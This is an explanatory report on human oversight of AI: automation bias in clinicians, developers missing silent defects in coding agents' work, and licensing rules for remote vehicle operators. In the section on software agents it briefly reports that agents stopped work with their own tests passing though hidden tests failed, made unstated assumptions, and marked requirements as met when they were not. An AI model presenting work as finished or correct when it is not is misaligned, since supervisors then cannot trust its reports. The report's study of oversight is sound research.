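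Average accuracy can hide a poor detection rate. If right feedback always raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong feedback always lowered it by 9.6, their average accuracy would improve unless the AI was wrong more than about 58% of the time. A hospital could therefore introduce the AI, see its students' average accuracy improve, and not notice that they were accepting its errors.

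Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast imaging cases. A language model wrote the cases and estimated the risk of cancer, and two radiologists checked them. Each resident saw some cases with a sound estimate and some with a deliberately wrong one:

| Residents | Correct decision about care with a sound estimate | With a wrong estimate |
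|---|---|---|
| First three years | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The senior residents did about equally well with good and bad advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. Junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. When the AI wrongly suggested that a cancer was low risk, junior residents chose the correct care in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when its estimate was accurate.

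All the senior residents had completed a hospital rotation in breast imaging, but they also had more years of training in general, so the rotation may not be what protected them. The errors were also large, with the wrong estimates differing from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. The cases described the images in words, so residents only had to see that the written findings did not match the estimate. Checking AI estimates on real scans would often be harder, because the supervisor might also have to notice a faint abnormality.

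### A course in AI literacy

The doctors and nurses in these studies were trained in medicine. Many employers would rather give their staff a short course on AI, which is cheaper than years of specialist training. Between June and August 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with physicians who had already taken such a course (*NEJM AI*, 2026).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who, according to its abstract, had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged, while the other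 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a scoring system that gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. Someone who was misled about the diagnosis could therefore still earn some points.

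| | Unchanged advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the harm from a single error, because half the advice in the group with errors was sound. If the sound advice did no harm, the reasoning score fell by about 23 points, before adjustment, where the advice was wrong. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

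The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training was not enough to protect these physicians, but it does not show whether the training helped. Everyone had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course reduced the harm if untrained physicians would have lost more than 14 points from the same errors, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and made physicians more trusting if they would have lost fewer.

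Telling them apart would take four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without errors in the advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial, could not do this either, because all 60 physicians had been trained in AI and only their access to a language model was randomized.

Learning about AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally with either label. If people give too much weight to advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of language models deals with only part of the problem.

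### Practising with a system that fails

Some older experiments randomised the training, though with students rather than professionals. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent readings.

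The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without the aid. The researchers then warned everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training with the aid, it worked perfectly for half the students and failed to report two of ten faults for the others. The experimenter told this second group afterwards how many faults they had detected.

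In the test that followed, the aid failed to report the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with two failures in training. A warning is easy to give and to record on a certificate, but here it was much less effective than practice.

The advantage did not last, because the other students also learned from the first failure in the test. When the aid failed to report another fault soon afterwards, 22.2% of these students missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with failures. Training may therefore mainly help people catch the first failure, which would still be valuable in a job where that failure could kill someone.

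Practice also helped only with the kind of failure the students had met in training. At the end of the test, the aid reported a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid failed to report.

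Similarly, students who searched for letters in the experiments by Becker and colleagues improved mainly at finding the letter they had seen more often. A training course for supervisors would therefore need to include each important kind of failure. This is manageable for an aid that only sounds alarms and diagnoses faults, but a developer checking a coding agent would need to practise with many more kinds of failure.

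A larger experiment found that seeing a wrong diagnosis did protect people from accepting a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), randomly assigned 88 engineering students to work with a similar aid for either 30 minutes or two hours. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

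The nine students who accepted the wrong diagnosis without having seen an earlier failure had all passed a test in diagnosing faults unaided, and the researchers had told them always to check the aid. They accepted the error despite having the skill and instruction that a credential would normally certify.

Checking did not always protect students from wrong advice. Of the 11 who followed it, five had opened all the displays they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of the five seemed to have looked without taking in the information. In a log of clicks, they would have looked like careful supervisors. A licence examiner should therefore score whether candidates catch the error, not just whether they follow the checking procedure.

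In the two experiments, practice with failures reduced acceptance of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. This seems to conflict only partly with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the two experiments. The groups were small. One half of the students made nine errors and the other half made two, so a few different decisions would have made the benefit look much less certain.

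Both experiments tested the students on the same day they experienced the failures, so neither shows how often an employer should repeat the training. In the longer version of Reichenbach's experiment, students who had seen an early failure still checked more after two hours, but a supervisor may work for months before an AI agent makes a serious mistake.

### Warnings, lessons and explanations

Warnings may be worth giving even if practice works better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Most groups had help with the first 60 pictures from an AI that tended to make one kind of error, and participants then judged 25 alone. People who had been warned about errors were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students, so their results show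 that practice adds something to a warning but don't show that a warning is useless.

Teaching people where an AI is likely to fail has had mixed results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested this with questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. After the lessons, people became better at predicting a language model's errors in 10 subjects but worse in 4. The researchers measured this separately from the combined accuracy of people and AI. That makes the result relevant to supervisors, who need to know when to be suspicious. A list of weak subjects will go out of date when the developer releases a new model.

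A lecture followed by practice may not be enough either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then worked on diagnoses with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell when its influence helped and when it harmed them. The study was a small pilot, and the students had little clinical training, so they may have lacked the medical knowledge to recognise a bad answer.

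Better software may not make training unnecessary. In an earlier experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, clinicians' accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased. Adding explanations of the AI's predictions reduced the loss only to about nine points (AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

Offering people a choice of answers did not solve the problem either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 122 questions that researchers sent to people because a model had low confidence in its answers and was likely to be wrong. The model answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing its two most likely answers helped people considerably on the 46 but not meaningfully on the 76, where they adopted the model's incorrect answers more often than not.

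### How unusual are the errors in these experiments?

To learn anything from a short session, researchers have to plant far more errors than a supervisor would normally meet:

| Experiment | People | Cases with wrong AI output | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Kücking and colleagues | 210 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
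| Qazi and colleagues (group with errors) | 22 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Sánchez points out that the AI in Dratsch's experiment was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, so we cannot use the results to estimate how much harm automation bias does in routine screening. An AI that was wrong less often would do less total harm. But people might also catch a smaller share of its errors, as happened with rare cancers in the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues, particularly if months of good advice make people more trusting.

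Suppose a supervisor catches 50% of errors in an experiment where half of the AI's outputs are wrong, but only 30% at work, where 1% are wrong. Among 1,000 outputs, the supervisor would miss 250 errors in the experiment and 7 at work. Harm would be much lower at work, but the experiment would overstate the supervisor's detection rate there.

The evidence that people become more trusting over time is unclear. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses before the final failure and those who had seen 20. But 20 is very few compared with the thousands of correct outputs a radiologist or remote assistant might see before an error.

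The simulated setting could also bias the results in either direction. Participants had no real patients to protect, which may have made them careless. But they had volunteered and had few other duties, which may have made them more careful than a tired doctor at the end of a shift.

The small number of errors per person limits what the experiments can show about credentials. Kücking and colleagues gave each participant three wrong recommendations, which let them compare the average of 90 certified participants with that of 120 others. They could not reliably tell which of the 90 were good supervisors, because someone who catches two errors in three on average would still miss all three about 4% of the time. A certificate may therefore predict better checking across a group but be a weak guide to how well a particular applicant would check.

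## People overseeing software agents: experience, confidence and missed defects

Participants in the experiments with wrong AI advice usually judged a single recommendation, while someone supervising a software agent has to judge the result of many decisions they did not make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words before the user's next turn. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

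An agent's decisions can include assumptions that it never mentions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get different prices. Only two people noticed the assumption. Nothing in such an answer looks wrong, so supervisors have to realize on their own that there is an assumption to check.

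An agent's work can also look finished when it isn't. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents built software in stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent stopped with its own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed a set of hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a supervisor could infer almost nothing from a pass on the agent's own tests. Agents' statements about their work are more reliable, but not reliable enough to replace checking. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that in one codebase written entirely by AI, roughly one in four or five of Claude's responses contained an inaccuracy.

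Programmers find even a small piece of an agent's work hard to judge. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result). The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Their detection rate was therefore 49% and their false alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

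### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch a coding agent's errors when nothing signals a problem. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up the charges and refunds on members' accounts. The agent wrote the code, and participants could then read it, edit it, try it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They also had to run automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functions.

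Everyone met each of three conditions twice:

| Condition | Automatic checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Passed | No defect to find |
| Silent defect | Passed | Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |
| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment exposing the problem | Participants readily identified the fault |

A silent defect counted as caught only if the participant fixed it, so distrusting everything was not enough to score well. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for the correct code, so we don't know how much needless work the more careful participants did.

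People caught some defects far more often than others. Nine of 12 people fixed code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that treated back-to-back gym classes as overlapping. An examiner who set only one of these tasks would get a very misleading idea of how well the candidates supervise.

Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so employers can't rely on supervisors to say when they need a second opinion.

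After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that students who had practised with a failing aid missed fewer of its failures. But everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

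A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be due to who happened to be in it.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

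The refund task shows how someone can do well on the first two and fail the third. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, might miss this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. The participant had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code, realise what it meant, and repair it.

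The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks with silent defects:

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following these steps. In 37 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they had done some extra checking. Most often these checks were too general, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, like the students who opened all the right displays and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

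An employer who audited supervisors by counting their checks would therefore have passed most of the people who missed a defect. Counting keystrokes would be no better, because participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed one), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

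Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves high had not checked more than people who rated themselves low. A supervisor might use these self-ratings to decide which work to recheck, but an examiner could not use them to compare candidates.

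### Programming skill and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves better at Python caught more silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Their experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests employers should test candidates' programming before asking how long they have used agents.

The least experienced group, six beginners, caught 2 of 12 defects, and the most experienced, seven advanced programmers, caught 8 of 14. These groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even the advanced programmers missed almost half the defects, and the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

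Supervising AI agents may tire skilled programmers as much as others. In the experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the mental workload of understanding code at all levels of experience. Without AI, participants with more knowledge of the programming language Java read code more efficiently, but there was no sign that using AI added less to their workload.

In Anthropic's usage data, a programming background seems to matter little. People in software-related jobs reached "verified success" in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Expertise in the particular task mattered more. After adjustment for the kind of work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise.

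However, this measure of success is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. It required evidence such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation that the work was done. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the automatic checks, and most participants who missed one were confident that the work was right. Sessions with missed defects like these could easily count as verified successes.

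The expertise ratings also depend partly on how people supervised. Claude assigned them from the transcripts, based partly on what users asked it to verify and whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone who caught many errors would therefore tend to be rated as more expert. To find out whether expertise predicts error detection, a hospital or software company would need to measure expertise before the work began.

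### Would a better display help?

If people miss errors because the record of an agent's work is too long, a clearer display might help more than a credential. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explored this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

In the first study, participants used the standard display. They and the agent together got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

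In the second study, participants judged finished work with the help of three experimental summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. They caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written answer and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

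When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. If the agent looks up ticket prices on the right website but picks the wrong day, a flowchart of its steps can still look correct.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged answers with the new display and with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong:

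| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of answers caught and rejected follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the detection rate stayed at 54%. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect of the new display in either direction.

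Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, which would help someone who checks many results a day. But they were also more confident about the errors they missed. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. Supervisors who get faster with such a display may also come to trust the ticks.

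### How developers check agents at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, occasionally watching it work, and reviewing the result. Much of their effort went into preventing errors, which a test of error detection would not measure.

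They rarely watched the agent as it worked. When they reviewed its output, they relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well

The last of these is particularly worrying, because the developer is least likely to spot a mistake there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". This developer might well deserve a credential in software engineering, but it would not show that they could review Go.

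Others were stricter. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code behaved. Shortcuts can be sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, show how experienced developers decide where to spend their attention, but they did not measure how many errors those developers miss. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers.

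A larger and more recent survey suggests that people who carefully check one part of an agent's work do not necessarily check other parts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of them often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers, 67%, was not significantly different.

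An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code it writes. For example, an agent could delete a customer database while writing a function that has no defects. A credential that tested only code review would not test whether a supervisor can catch such actions.

Knowing about the risks was not associated with more careful approval either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Relevant knowledge also did not reliably protect the physicians who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training.

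Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, less often gave quick approval to four risky types of action, including destructive commands. These findings are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless action is not a mistake. But half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More time might help these developers as much as more training.

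### What approvals and interruptions show

Companies that make agents can see what users do without asking them. Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent take all its actions without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the same research.

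Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. This is plausible, but part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the default settings. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

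Experienced users interrupt more often, but this does not show that they catch a larger share of errors. Suppose a new user interrupts an agent 50 times in 1,000 turns. The agent makes 40 errors, and 20 of the interruptions stop one. An experienced user gives the agent harder work, and it makes 100 errors in 1,000 turns. This user interrupts 90 times and stops 40 errors. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often, but catches 40% of the errors instead of 50% and misses 60 instead of 20.

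Many interruptions also have nothing to do with a dangerous error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds. A count of interruptions in the logs would include these cases even if the agent had done exactly what it was told, and would leave out errors that users find in a later review.

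*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. These rates were similar whether people wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. Yet people who left all the code to the agent let through about three times as many new security vulnerabilities per line. An automatic scanner found 0.47 per 1,000 added lines in their sessions, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work.

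A company could measure a supervisor's detection rate by planting harmless errors, as long as it also counted the ones the supervisor found in the final review.

### Certificates for supervising agents

Several organisations already sell credentials for supervising AI agents. Certiprof's *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* costs $200. Candidates have 60 minutes to answer 40 questions and need 80% to pass. Certiprof calls it the world's first professional certification for managers of AI agents. The certification covers governance, performance monitoring and risk, redesigning work for teams of humans and agents, ethics and regulation, and business impact.

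A US government training catalogue lists two courses from Tonex. The *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)* covers governance models, compliance and whether AI tools can be audited. The *Human-AI Collaboration & Oversight Certification Bootcamp* covers shared control and ways to detect anomalies that AI filters miss. NVIDIA offers a certificate for people who build agents. Human interaction and oversight make up 5% of its exam, and that part is about designing systems that people can oversee.

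This knowledge may help a manager decide what an agent is allowed to do and who is responsible for it. It is much less clear that it helps anyone find a defect. Certiprof's exam allows an average of 90 seconds per question, whereas in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on the task.

None of these certificates appears to have a published test of its predictive validity. A general web search for agent-oversight certificates in December 2026 found none, but a dedicated search of the research literature might.

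Such a test would be feasible. Researchers could give certified and uncertified developers of similar programming skill the same agent-written code, with silent defects in some of it. If uncertified developers fixed 39% of the defects, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and certified ones fixed 50%, the researchers would need about 320 defects per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two defects per person, each group would need somewhat more than 160 people, because one person's two results are likely to be similar.

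## Remote vehicle operators: licence rules, simulator studies and incident investigations

California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles and Germany's rules for remote drivers require licences, good driving records and training, but neither requires proof that a supervisor can detect a machine's errors. Governments could test this skill, since they already test people before letting them drive. The supervisor of a driverless vehicle may have only seconds to judge a scene, sometimes through cameras and from another state, whereas a software developer can usually reread an agent's code before using it.

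### Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

A safety driver sits at the wheel while the vehicle drives itself, and must be able to take over immediately. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time from another location. A remote assistant only advises the vehicle or gives it a new goal. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines the roles in much the same way.

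Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants need to notice different things. A safety driver has to spot errors that nothing has flagged, such as a car failing to slow down for a pedestrian. A remote driver controls the vehicle directly, so they mainly need to watch for equipment faults, such as a frozen video feed. A remote assistant mostly responds to requests that the vehicle sends when it can't resolve a situation.

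A remote assistant who answers every question correctly will still miss errors when the vehicle doesn't request help. Suppose a fleet's cars would make an error in 100 dangerous situations without help, and they request help in 30 of them. Assistants who are right 95% of the time would prevent 28 or 29 of the errors, and perfect assistants would prevent 30. If the cars requested help more often, the assistants could prevent dozens more.

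### What California requires

Under California's testing rules, a safety driver must have held a driving licence for the past three years and have no more than one violation point. They must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, or been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years. The manufacturer must also train them. The training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations and time at the wheel with an experienced driver, who teaches them what the system can and can't do.

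Remote drivers need the same licence history and driving record, and they also need a state permit, as safety drivers do. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, gives the limit for remote drivers as zero points, but the adopted text allows one.

Remote assistants need only a valid licence. The rules set no minimum number of years and do not require a check of the assistant's driving record. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so companies can employ assistants abroad.

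Companies may only assign remote drivers and assistants the types of task they are trained and certified to do. Everyone must first complete basic training and an assessment of their knowledge of the driving system, the software tools and when to pass a problem to someone else. They then train for each type of task. The assessments must allow "sufficient evaluation of a person's readiness to respond".

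This last requirement is California's closest equivalent to a test of error detection. A company could meet it by showing assistants recordings of school buses, some with active signals, and counting the wrong answers. A quiz about the software might also be enough, because the rules set no pass mark or number of cases and do not mention an outside examiner.

The DMV originally proposed a state permit for remote assistants too. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea after commenters said that assistants do not perform the driving task. It also thought permits would burden companies whose assistants often change jobs. The permits were meant to help the state oversee driving records, so they would have been weak evidence that an assistant can catch errors. But the argument that assistants do not perform the driving task understates how much can depend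 on them. A car that controls its own steering may still drive past a school bus because an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

California also changed what companies must report. During testing, they used to report disengagements, in which a safety driver switched off the automated mode because the technology had failed or safety required it. They now report cases in which the driver took over after a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. The DMV made the change because the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers. Neither kind of report shows what share of errors safety drivers catch, because neither includes the errors they missed. The new reports may also omit cases in which an alert driver corrects a bad decision by a system that is working as designed.

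### Germany's remote drivers and American drone pilots

Germany's rules for remote drivers, set out in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. Remote drivers must be at least 21 and work from inside Germany for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company responsible for operating it. They must also have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for at least three years without a break, and have no more than three penalty points.

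The keeper's training course must cover 11 topics, including transmission delay, possible faults in the video link, and the effects of workload on awareness of the surroundings. Afterwards, the keeper must regularly check that the driver handles the vehicle competently, by accompanying or recording drives or by using a simulator. The keeper may not use a driver who fails these checks. Repeated checks are better evidence of competence than a certificate that someone earned years ago. A simulator could include seeded faults, such as a frozen picture, but the regulation does not require them, so a driver could pass without being tested on one.

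Unusually, Germany also requires research on whether its rules work. The keeper of each approved vehicle must arrange an independent study of how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers, and whether the regulation's requirements are suitable. Final reports are due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first is unlikely to appear before December 2028. If the researchers record both drivers' results in the simulator checks and their later mistakes on the road, they could estimate how well the checks predict those mistakes.

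Germany regulates autonomous vehicles separately from remote driving, under a 2021 law and a 2022 regulation. Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), an earlier draft of the remote driving rules, describes the two as a complete legal framework for autonomous vehicles. These vehicles have a technical supervisor who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving, so the job is closer to a remote assistant's than to a remote driver's.

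In 2012, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required most US drone pilots to hold a certificate for flying crewed aircraft, according to *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012). In 2016, the FAA introduced a separate certificate for commercial pilots of small drones, which newcomers earn by passing a written test, with no flying test. The newer credential requires knowledge of the job itself rather than skill at a related task, but neither credential measures how often a pilot notices that a drone's automation has failed.

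| Role | Licence and record | Training | Proof of detecting system errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, California | Three years, at most one point | Manufacturer's course, including the system's limits | None specified |
| Remote driver, California | Three years, at most one point | Course and assessment for each type of task | None specified |
| Remote assistant, California | Any valid licence | Course and assessment for each type of request | None specified |
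| Remote driver, Germany | Three years, at most three points | Keeper's course, then regular checks of driving | None specified |
| Commercial pilot of small drones, United States (2016 rules) | No driving or crewed aircraft licence | Written test | None specified |

### What companies disclose about their remote assistants

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. All seven companies refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without this figure, outsiders who learn of a mistake can't tell how rare such mistakes are.

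Waymo and Motional were the only companies in the survey with remote assistants who had no American driving licence. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need a local licence instead. At Motional, a few assistants have no licence because of a physical disability, and the rest have an American one.

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of American traffic law. That knowledge matters when an assistant has to decide whether a car may turn at a particular sign. It matters much less when the assistant has to decide whether an object in the road is a plastic bag, because the answer depends on what the assistant can see. A test on the company's own prompts would be better evidence of competence than a foreign or an American licence, and it could also cover the local traffic rules that assistants need.

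Remote workers see a slightly outdated picture. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 miles per hour travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay could be dangerous for a remote driver but matters little to an assistant advising a stationary car. Germany limits the combined delay of pictures and control signals to 200 milliseconds for remote driving. Above that limit, the driver must slow down in proportion, for example from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour at a delay of 250 milliseconds. The companies in Markey's survey appear to have set their own limits.

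Some companies also combine remote assistance with remote driving. Tesla told Markey that its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of Tesla's crash reports to the federal government was classed as a remote operator collision. People who do both jobs need to show that they can control the car as well as respond to its requests for help.

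Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. It also says that Waymo reviews applicants' driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs, and checks their colour vision and spatial recognition. A US team with extra certification deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

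Good colour vision helps an assistant recognise red lights, and spatial skill may help them make sense of several camera views, but someone with both can still answer carelessly. Waymo's list does not include the share of prompts that assistants answer correctly.

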